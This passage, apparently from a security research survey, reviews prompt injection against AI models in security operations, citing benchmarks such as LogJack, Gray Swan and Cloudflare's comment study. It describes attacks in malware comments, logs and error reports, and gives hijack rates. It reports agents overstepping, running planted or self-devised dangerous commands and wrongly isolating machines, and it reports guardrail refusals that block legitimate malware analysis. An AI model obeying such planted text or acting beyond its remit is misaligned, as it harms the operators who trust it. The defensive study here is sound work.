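Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, which was already old when they published. Better models could make their study irrelevant, and recent results give this objection considerable support. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attackers hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, in 31.5%. The Decoder later reported that Claude Opus 5, protected by Anthropic's own software, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

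Agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved even more at resisting injected commands. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports two successes in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. The tests changed between releases, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the new tests are unlikely to explain all of it.

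OpenAI's failure rates are also low. TechRepublic reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In October, OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Direct attacks almost never succeed in these tests, but nearly 3% of indirect attacks, the kind that logs carry, still do. That rate could be enough for an intruder who can send a hundred requests an hour, although TechRepublic points out that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and not the chance of a breach in practice.

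The low figures depend heavily on who is attacking. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. These attacks are fixed, however, and scores can shift when the collection changes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 at its release. The rate was 4.8% in the September results, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

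Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance, and its coding tests show how large the effect can be. The tests use Shade, a Gray Swan program that uses search and reinforcement learning to learn how to attack. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each one. In 2026 it built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. Probes are separate checks that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

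| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's resistance fell from more than 97% of attempts to fewer than 10%, although the model had not changed. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

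Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test and doesn't regard it as a forecast. It argues that real attackers don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. The first point applies fairly strongly to a SOC, since an outsider never sees the model's summary and so can't learn which wording worked. The second is weaker there, because public servers receive hostile requests all day and a few dozen more with odd text would hardly stand out.

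When a classifier judges that a request to Fable 5.1 touches on dangerous cyber activity, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in the stronger coding test went that way, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which is encouraging, though the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Logs of SQL injection and password theft might also set off the classifier. A SOC that pays for the newest model could therefore have the older one reading its most hostile evidence, and it would need to test for this on its own logs.

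Newer and more capable models aren't always more resistant. The cheaper Sonnet 5 did far better than Opus 5 against both attackers. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, covers more developers. Attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 7.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0% and xAI's Grok 4.5 in 91.4%. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company credits new training for making Astra more robust to jailbreaks, a related problem. Over the same period, Moonshot's rate rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but that doesn't explain the differences between them. Shah's *LogJack*, which tests agents that can run commands, also found differences between models.

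These figures may not carry over to triage. Gray Swan's benchmark counts irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. PromptArmor's objectives include data theft and ransomware. Developers can train a model to be wary of web page instructions to send files to a stranger, because such instructions are suspicious in themselves. A forged note that the security team has approved a scan contains no unusual request, and labelling the entry benign is part of the model's job. A model could therefore score close to zero on these benchmarks and still accept the note.

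In Anthropic's September tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5. This gives some reason to worry about planted text that claims false authority. However, the finding comes from an audit of the model's general behaviour rather than a test with logs, so it may not hold for text planted in a user agent.

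## Text planted in malware and source code

An attacker fills only some fields of a log but writes nearly all of a malicious file, so a model judging suspected malware gets nearly all its evidence from the file's author.

### How a file becomes a prompt

A script can go into the prompt as it stands. Software pastes the PowerShell or JavaScript code after the model's instructions, comments included.

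A compiled program needs more preparation because its machine code is hard to read and often too long for a prompt. Analysis tools therefore extract the parts most likely to be useful. One tool lists the strings, or runs of readable characters in the file, such as error messages and web addresses. Others collect the metadata, such as the claimed maker and version, and the imported functions, which are services the program takes from the operating system or other software. An invoice viewer that imports functions for recording keystrokes deserves a closer look. A decompiler, such as the free tool Ghidra, reconstructs approximate source code from the machine code. The pipeline then puts these results in the prompt and asks the model for a verdict or an explanation.

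Compilers discard comments, but Crawford and colleagues have shown that a sentence stored as a string can survive compilation and decompilation and mislead an analysis agent. The program doesn't have to display the sentence or act on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, points out that the tools have worked correctly, because the file does contain the sentence. The mistake comes later, if the model obeys the sentence or takes it as true.

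### The reported cases

The practice goes back at least to 2025. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces it through 84 malware samples in four families, which Cisco collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is FRUITSHELL, a simple PowerShell script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. In a comment at the top, the script's writer tells AI tools that it only does harmless arithmetic and needs no analysis. The script does no such arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, the same comment turned up word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. The idea was clearly spreading, but copying two lines takes little effort, so the spread is poor evidence that the comment works.

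The first public report of malware with text aimed at AI analysis was Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many companies' detectors. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained an open order to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file held no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the order and carried on with the analysis. The test was small, but its result agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's labelling results for open orders. Skynet looked unfinished, since it collected sensitive files but only printed their contents on the infected machine.

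A year later the planted text was more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that takes commands through the messaging service Telegram and can steal browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program carries 38 fake system messages, surrounded by markers like those an analysis pipeline might put around its own data. The messages report an expired login token, a full disk, a lack of memory and a string of failed operations. An agent that treated them as real might respond as if its own session had failed and abandon the file. Imitating structure in this way worked well against GPT-4o-mini's summaries, but SentinelLABS reports no test of Gaslight on any model, so its research doesn't show whether the messages work.

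ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a much cruder case, a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs further malware. In a comment, the attackers asked for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently hoping that a model would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but does not name any model that the comment worked against.

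Similar techniques predate GuardBreaker. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, published in June, Schneier (2026) relayed a description of spyware that began with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. A test published the same month suggests that this approach can work.

### Wrong verdicts and denied analyses

The text planted in FRUITSHELL and Skynet is meant to produce a wrong verdict, in which the model calls the malware harmless. Gaslight and GuardBreaker contain text meant to cause denial of analysis, in which the model gives no verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) draws this distinction and tests denial of analysis on a real sample.

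The sample came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The file began with text that looked like a request involving classified documents about weapons. Cohen, of the software security company JFrog, gave it to several models through chat sites, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local machine. Claude returned no analysis in any of its set-ups. Gemini found the malware in its chat window but returned no analysis through its programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

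Cohen attributes the failures to guardrails, separate safety systems that check what enters and leaves a model and can cut off its answer. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its partial answer with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have helped. Cohen tested only one file and does not report exact model versions or how often each attempt was repeated, and developers often change their guardrails. Still, Gemini's two different results on the same file are good evidence that how a company deploys a model can matter as much as the model's ability.

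If a pipeline treats a model's refusal as "nothing found", the malware gets through. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to other detectors, to a person, or to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the file and records what it does. This is sound advice, but an attacker who can easily trigger refusals can fill the analysts' queue with them. ESET warns of a similar trick, in which planted text steers agents towards steps that need human approval. A sandbox can handle some of these files. The pipeline could also use the planted text to decide which files to check first, since few legitimate software packages open with a request about weapons.

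Ordinary detectors would have caught the Shai-Hulud sample without a model. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe code but do nothing themselves, yet it ran a program on installation. The Gaslight case shows the risk of relying too heavily on such detectors. On 23 June, a month after somebody had uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the service's static detectors, which examine a file without running it, flagged it. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, argues for several layers behind the model, including sandboxes and file reputation checks, and says some may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells such layers, but the Gaslight case supports using more than one.

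Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argued in August 2026 that organisations should be able to choose their own guardrails, so that an adversary cannot derail an investigation. A malware laboratory has good reason to let its model read text that a public chatbot should refuse. Looser guardrails would probably have let Claude finish analysing the Shai-Hulud file, but they would not help against Gaslight's fake error messages, because those contain no forbidden subject.

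### Comments and bulk

Fetterman reports that the most effective planted-text technique changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. A larger study suggests that file size can matter far more than the wording of the text.

Cloudflare (2026) uses language models to look for abuse on Workers, its service for running customers' scripts on its own servers. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. They then took 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing and a third for disguising the source of internet traffic. They made 23 versions of each, scattering between one and 1,000 reassuring comments through the code, and asked seven models whether each version was malicious. Cloudflare does not name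 the models but classes three as frontier (the most capable) and four as cheaper and faster. The study, published in April, took 18,400 model calls.

Twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The frontier models' rates stayed level or rose slightly with 20 comments, and rose by 7 to 13 percentage points with 1,000, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious. With 1,000 comments, another cheaper model flagged 68% of scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian.

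Size had a much larger effect. The table gives the average share of scripts that the models detected.

| Script size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

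Detection fell to between 12% and 18% for scripts over 3 MB, with or without comments. Within each size band, comments changed the rate by at most about seven percentage points, and the largest change was in a band of only three scripts.

The table also casts doubt on one of Cloudflare's main conclusions, that comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Detection averaged 53% for those files, compared with 67% for unaltered scripts and about 98% for files that were more than 25% comments. But 20 comments are a large part of a small script and almost nothing in a 3 MB one, so the low-percentage group must contain many of the large scripts, which the models missed anyway. Script size probably explains much of the apparent benefit of keeping comments to a small share of the file.

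The large scripts were mostly legitimate library code with a few malicious lines. Cloudflare gives two reasons why models missed those lines. Some files did not fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the researchers had to cut them. In others, the harmless code distracted the model from the malicious lines. The published rates do not show how much each reason contributed for the largest scripts. Even the model with the largest window could take only 2.8 MB, so every script over 3 MB lost some of its text, and in some cases the model may never have received the malicious lines.

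All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the study measures recall but not false positives. This matters for the cheaper model that started at 90%, which could read only 376 KB of a script, about an eighth of a 3 MB file. To reach 90%, it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest scripts, even if it caught every smaller one. It may have found real signs of abuse in the parts it read, or it may tend to label any large script malicious. Telling these apart would require testing it on harmless scripts.

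Hiding a few malicious lines in a large library is not really prompt injection, since nothing in the file addresses the model. An attacker may prefer it for that reason, because a filter that looks for suspicious sentences would let the file through. Stripping comments, which Cloudflare recommends, would barely shrink the file. Its advice to choose carefully which code to send when a file is too long is more relevant. ESET describes an attempt to get the same effect with prose, in which an npm package's author repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to use up the model's context window.

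A large number of comments can also prevent a model from giving a usable verdict. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the required format. A pipeline that blocks a script only when the model returns "malicious" would have let those scripts run.

### When planted text becomes a finding

Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI tools is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. This is a fair point about notes addressed to AI reviewers, but it is less convincing for false descriptions of what a program does, since legitimate programs also describe what they do. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that a false account of a program's purpose turned 30 of 35 malicious verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro into benign ones, and that 42.9% still came out benign when the prompt told the model to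 verify such claims.

Santos-Grueiro's benchmark, RARE-Bench (July 2026), measures the general problem, which Santos-Grueiro calls promotion. A tool extracts text correctly, but the pipeline then gives that text more authority than it warrants. The model may treat the text as an instruction, or the pipeline may present it as proof in a report or store a guess as a settled finding. Santos-Grueiro compiled harmless programs in matched versions, some with misleading text and some without. The matched versions pass the same checks on their behaviour, so a model that reaches different conclusions about them is responding to what the tools display, not to any tested difference in behaviour.

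Results for planted instructions vary widely. In a test of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 programs, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, and in none of the 40 clean cases. Presenting the program's text strictly as data cut this to 15 of 40. In a later test with output from real analysis tools, the same models proposed the planted action in none of 32 cases. In an earlier exploratory study of four models, only 7.9% of undefended responses to the misleading programs promoted the planted text in the way Santos-Grueiro was looking for. Planted instructions can therefore have a strong effect under some conditions, but 35 of 40 should not be taken as a typical rate.

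The results for proof are more consistent. They concern treating repeated copies of one source as separate evidence, a mistake that careful people also make. Suppose a program contains a string naming a password-stealing feature that it does not have. One tool lists the string, the decompiler shows it in the reconstructed code, and a third tool repeats it in a summary. The model drafts a report saying that the program steals passwords and cites all three records. A software check then counts enough supporting records to mark the claim as validated, even though all three come from the same string.

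In the 20-program test, a check that counted each record separately validated the false claim in 23 of 40 cases. A second check first grouped the records by where they came from in the program and validated it in none. Both accepted all 40 claims that had proper support. Both checks were applied to the same drafts, so the grouping alone caused the difference.

Santos-Grueiro then used three real analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, on 16 more programs. When a model saw all three tools' output together, the simple check validated all 32 false claims, and the check with grouping validated none. For eight of the programs, the model also saw each tool's output separately, and in those runs it never cited enough records for the false claim to pass. Analysts normally consult several tools because agreement between them is reassuring, but here that agreement was misleading. The experiment doesn't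 explain why models cited more records when the outputs were combined, since the layout and labels changed too.

For grouping to work, the pipeline has to record where each piece of text came from and keep that record out of the model's reach. If it flattens everything into one block of prose, a later check can't reliably recover the origins. Grouping also misses some errors. With clean programs, the simple check wrongly validated 6 of 32 claims, and grouping changed none of those decisions. The programs were small, artificial and harmless, so the rates for real malware could be quite different.

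A correct check can still fail to protect the analyst. The software checked only the structured claims in the models' draft reports, not the free-text field. In all 32 cases with the false claim, that field repeated it, whatever the check had decided. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having ordinary software write the final report from the checked claims alone.

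## What happens when the model can run commands

A false statement in a report does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent that can run commands can act on it immediately, using permissions its operator granted for legitimate work.

### From a false diagnosis to a command

Suppose a shop's checkout page fails and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent searches the error log and finds an entry that lists missing access rights as the cause and a command as the company's documented fix. An attacker wrote that part of the entry by sending the site input it could not handle. Genuine error reports also suggest fixes, so the agent copies the command into a tool call, and ordinary software runs it under the agent's credentials. The cloud provider checks those credentials and allows the change because the company gave the agent permission to make repairs, and the activity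 record shows an authorised agent doing maintenance.

The planted text in this example gives the agent an easy way to complete its task rather than an instruction to abandon it. Pasquini and colleagues tested this kind of text, which pairs a false cause with a matching remedy, on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three test applications. The remedies were to add a software source that the attacker controlled, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. Over 180 trials, the agents produced the attacker's remedy 90% of the time on average. The researchers then placed ten well-known injection phrases before the same kind of remedy, in the set-up where their attack had worked best. Every attempt failed, and in about half of them the agent identified the text as hostile.

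The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the explanation. An engineer asked to approve the fix would have seen an accurate detail from the company's own system.

Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's fix, because some companies leave the last step to a person. Their 90% success rate may therefore be higher than the rate at which the agent would run a harmful command.

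### How often agents ran planted commands

Shah counted the commands themselves in LogJack, a benchmark run on 9 and 10 April 2026. Its 42 items include application logs, error reports, software build output and records of account activity, all stored in real Amazon cloud resources and surrounded by realistic text. Thirty-two items carry a planted command. Some of these commands would widen access rights or copy out data, and six are meant to make the machine run a program of the attacker's choosing (remote code execution). The other ten items are harmless controls, which are ordinary errors and reports of incidents that staff had already resolved.

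Each agent could read these resources and write commands for Amazon's cloud or for a shell. A test program intercepted every command without running it. The program classed commands as dangerous if they matched certain text patterns, such as those for changing access rights, reading credentials or destroying data.

Shah gave every item to eight models five times under each of three system prompts. The active prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt also told the model to report its findings and execute no fixes. The encouraged prompt told the model to execute any fix it identified.

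A trial counted as a hijack if the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. It counted as influence if the model issued any dangerous command, including one the attacker hadn't planted. In the table, "noticed" is the share of attack trials in which the model detected the injection.

| Model | Hijack, active | Influence, active | Noticed, active | Dangerous commands on controls, active | Hijack, passive |
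|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
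| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Text that resembled routine documentation worked best, as Pasquini and colleagues also found. GPT-4o did not follow one item with a conspicuous override order in any of five trials, but it ran the command from another item, which cited a numbered company procedure, in all five. Devstral 2 justified one planted change to access rights by writing, "The resolution is documented in the logs."

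Six of the eight models attempted remote code execution under the active prompt. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials, and the two Claude models never did. The encouraged prompt raised the count for five of the six but lowered Llama's to 19, and the reason is unclear.

With the passive prompt, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in 2% of trials or fewer. The prompt is an easy precaution for a team that only wants a diagnosis, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant to make repairs. A model can also fail to follow it. Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials, which would have been impossible if it had no tool for making changes.

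These rates are less precise than they look. Shah gives a 95% interval of 79.9% to 91.2% for Llama's hijack rate, which treats the 160 trials as independent. But the trials were five repetitions of only 32 texts, so the true interval is wider. The agents could also run any command, and Shah accepts that production agents may have tighter limits.

### Commands the attacker did not write

Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued a dangerous one in 31 of 160 trials. Shah says the model devised these commands itself while investigating or attempting a repair. Sonnet issued none in 50 control trials, so the planted text probably prompted them. For example, a false report of an access problem could lead a model to reject the suggested command but loosen the access rules in its own way. This would not help an attacker who needs one exact command, but it might be enough for one who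 wants weaker settings or a disrupted service.

Some of the 31 may have been fairly mild. An engineer might reasonably read credentials during an investigation, and Shah did not validate the patterns used to classify what was dangerous.

The test program also stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, because its own response to that command could affect what the model did next. Shah seems mistaken to conclude that the influence rates are therefore lower bounds, since one dangerous command is enough for a trial to count. But stopping early could have lowered the hijack rates. In Sonnet's 31 trials, the planted command might have come next, so Sonnet's 0% hijack rate covers only the first dangerous command in each trial.

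Shah counts a command as a hijack only if it exactly copies the attacker's, which also lowers the hijack rates. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified an item as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system. Because the command had been altered, it did not count as a hijack.

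Gemini's response shows that a model can notice an injection and still do part of what the attacker wants. A warning is separate from a tool call, so the call goes ahead unless software halts the agent when a warning appears. The model may also treat only the most obviously hostile part of an entry as false and accept the rest.

Shah makes the more general claim that high detection rates do not prevent dangerous commands, but the totals cited for the two Claude models don't establish this. Sonnet detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. These add up to 146, so there may be no trial in which it did both. The same is true of Opus, with 128 and 25. If the dangerous commands came only from trials in which the model missed the injection, better detection would help a great deal.

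### Agents that act too readily

Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on the harmless controls. Several of those controls describe repairs that staff had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat them. An agent that repeats them is dangerous even without an attack. This general tendency to act must account for some of Llama's 99.4% influence rate.

With the passive prompt, Llama issued no dangerous commands on the controls but still ran planted ones in 30% of attack trials. The prompt stopped it from acting on ordinary log text but did not reliably stop it from following an attacker's instructions.

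Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18% of control trials and 15.6% of attack trials, so the planted text did not make it issue them more often. But in 14 of the 25 attack trials where it issued one, it ran the attacker's command. Injection seems to have changed which dangerous command Opus ran. The comparison is rough because there were only ten controls, and they were not copies of the attack items with the planted text removed.

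Models show the same readiness in security work itself. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an incident of up to 15 steps, in which an attacker moves from a phishing email to stolen passwords, then to other machines and finally to the company's data. Meanwhile, a model reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each and recorded how often they took at least one of these actions wrongly.

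| Model | Took any containment action | Took at least one wrong one | First action, average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often also acted against something harmless. Depending on the model, only 37% to 55% of actions came after a check of trusted evidence about the target.

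Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longest before acting and made mistakes in the fewest incidents. Much of that lower rate comes from incidents in which it did nothing, even though an attack was under way in all of them. When it did act, it made at least one mistake 72% of the time, about the same as DeepSeek's 70%. The scoring does not penalise letting an attack continue, so a SOC that chose an agent only by its mistake rate could end up with one that fails to stop intruders.

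Barnes counted injection separately, as any tool call containing a name or address that appeared only in planted text. Planted text written to fit the security setting produced such calls at rates of 15% to 25%, depending on the model, while obvious orders produced them at no more than 7%. These rates are well below the rates of wrong action, which suggests that many of the mistakes were unrelated to injection. But every incident contained planted text, so the study can't show how the models behave without it. The count also excludes cases where planted text led a model to treat the incident as more serious and isolate a machine the attacker had never named.

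### Guards that missed planted text inside logs

Shah also passed the tool results through commercial and open-source guards, set to record verdicts without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items, the one with the conspicuous override order. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also flagged one attack item, along with a harmless control. Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's guard for its Bedrock service does not inspect tool results, so it had no score. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently.

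According to Shah, the guards recognised the same texts when the surrounding log was removed, though the paper gives no counts for this. Shah thinks this is because developers train such classifiers mainly on direct orders, while timestamps, service names and error codes make planted text look like routine operations. Pasquini and colleagues also got false remedies past Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which supports the finding. A guard could therefore do far better when a security team tests it on isolated suspicious sentences than when it checks the team's logs.

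Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's reward programme for security flaws. Google replied that ways around its guardrails were "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google therefore does not pay for such reports, though it may still improve the product. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft, but the paper records no reply.

### A resistant model in a different test

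Sonnet 4.6 was not hijacked in any of 160 attempts in April. In August, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the same model, followed planted text in nine of ten attempts in Tenet's GhostJacking demonstration, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. Ten attempts are few, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

The two tests differ in several ways that might explain their different results. Tenet tested Claude Code, a finished product with its own instructions and tools, whereas Shah used a short prompt and a simple test program. Tenet could fit its text to one task, while Shah used fixed items across many. Tenet also counted the harmful result without requiring an exact copy. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that Tenet had one AI session develop an attack on another, using each refusal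 to improve the next attempt. If Tenet refined its firewall text in a similar way, the result resembles that of Gray Swan's stronger attacker against Claude Opus 5.

In the firewall demonstration, which used Cloudflare's service, the planted text looked like a scanner's finding about the company's domain settings. The agent had permission to change those settings, so it changed them and reported the supposed problem as resolved.

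Tenet attacked two other services by planting false error reports. Datadog, a monitoring service, issues keys that websites use to send it error data, and many sites expose these keys in their public pages. Tenet used one to plant an urgent alert, and Claude Code ran the attacker's program while investigating it, exposing secrets and cloud credentials. Sentry, which tracks software errors, has an AI assistant called Seer. Seer read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding, and a second agent then carried out the fix. The attacker's text looked like a trusted product's conclusion when it reached the agent that could run commands, which is a more dangerous form of the promotion that Santos-Grueiro measured in malware reports.

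All the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*. However, Tenet counted exposed systems on the open internet. It found more than 2,700 Datadog keys, nearly 2,400 equivalent Sentry identifiers, and at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be open to the attack, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

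Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by reporting that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on how many use the services, since the article says 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also connects an agent that reads the firewall's log and can change the company's domain settings.

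Tenet told the three companies in June and presented the work on 9 August. It says that it reported everything, that whatever could be fixed had been fixed by then, and that the companies acknowledge they cannot fix the underlying pattern on their side. This is Tenet's account, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, but the claim is plausible because a logging service doesn't control the permissions a customer gives an agent.

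### When the harmful action is a routine one

An agent that reviews firewall logs has little reason to redirect a company's email, so a simple rule could catch the attempt. Response agents in a SOC are harder to police because their normal work includes disruptive actions, such as blocking addresses and cutting machines off from the network, and an attacker only has to change the target.

Nguyen calls this actuator hijacking, after the part of a machine that carries out a movement. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only needs to generate activity that a monitored machine will log. Nguyen's preprint demonstrates the attack on a deployed system where a model read the logs and its decisions went to the firewall without human review. Three of the eight attack scenarios succeeded when the system had no defences. In one of them, the system took the network down by blocking its own gateway,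 the device that connects the network to the outside.

LogJack's list of dangerous patterns would be little help here, because the operator authorised the model to block addresses. Barnes's measure is more relevant because it checks where the target's name came from. Nguyen's defence similarly traces every argument of a privileged action to a trusted field, and successes fell from three of the eight scenarios to none with it. That is weak evidence for the defence, particularly with one model and one deployment. However, the single success in the gateway case is enough to show that planted log text can reach a working firewall. Seymour also lists tool calls directed by an attacker among the effects of text planted in a SOC's logs, but doesn't say how often they occurred.

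## Normalising text before the model reads it

Normalisation rewrites text into one standard form before a pipeline judges whether it is hostile, so that the filter, the model and the analyst all work from the same characters. Without it, a filter that searches log fields for the word "picnic" will miss the word in a web address where the "p" is written as `%70`. A model may still recognise the word, and an analyst will see it if their log viewer decodes addresses.

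### The operations in order

The normaliser starts with **bounded decoding**, which undoes up to a set number of layers of encoding. These encodings include percent codes in web addresses, character codes in web pages, and Base64, which can represent any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A check made on the encoded version does not apply to the decoded version, so *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until the system has classified it again.

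Decoding can also help the attacker. Pasquini and colleagues attacked three applications, and in one of them they could plant text only in web addresses, where percent codes garbled it so badly that the agent sometimes ignored it. The attack succeeded 82% of the time there, compared with 97% in the easiest application. A decoder would have restored the garbled text for the agent. Decoding is still worthwhile, because models can often read such codes unaided, and a filter that can't read them will miss text that the model understands.

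Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes variants of many ordinary letters and digits, called **compatibility forms**, such as the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting. A standard conversion called NFKC replaces them with the plain versions, but this can lose meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25.

**Look-alike letters** need a separate mapping table, because NFKC does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a look identical on screen but have different code points. Replacing every Cyrillic а with a Latin a would mangle Russian names. It would also turn a fake web domain spelled with one Cyrillic letter into the real one, so a model reading a phishing email would see a link to the company's own site. If a SOC makes this replacement, it should at least tell the model that the original mixed two alphabets.

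**Invisible and direction-changing characters** can make the text a person sees differ from the text that is stored. A zero-width space can split a word that a filter is looking for, while the word still looks whole on screen. Direction characters let Arabic or Hebrew sit beside English, but they can also make a screen show letters in a different order from the one the model reads. Removing all these characters can damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and some emoji use zero-width characters.

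**Control characters** include line breaks, tabs and codes that control a terminal. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security-hardened version of a personal AI assistant, replaces them with a visible placeholder before writing to the activity log, so that a line break in the logged text can't start a forged entry.

**Length limits** leave less room for injected instructions and keep scanning times down. Metere's scanner for sensitive data accepts up to about a million characters by default, because some search patterns become extremely slow on long input. For longer text, the calling program can choose to scan only the beginning. An injection filter could safely do the same only if the model also received just that part.

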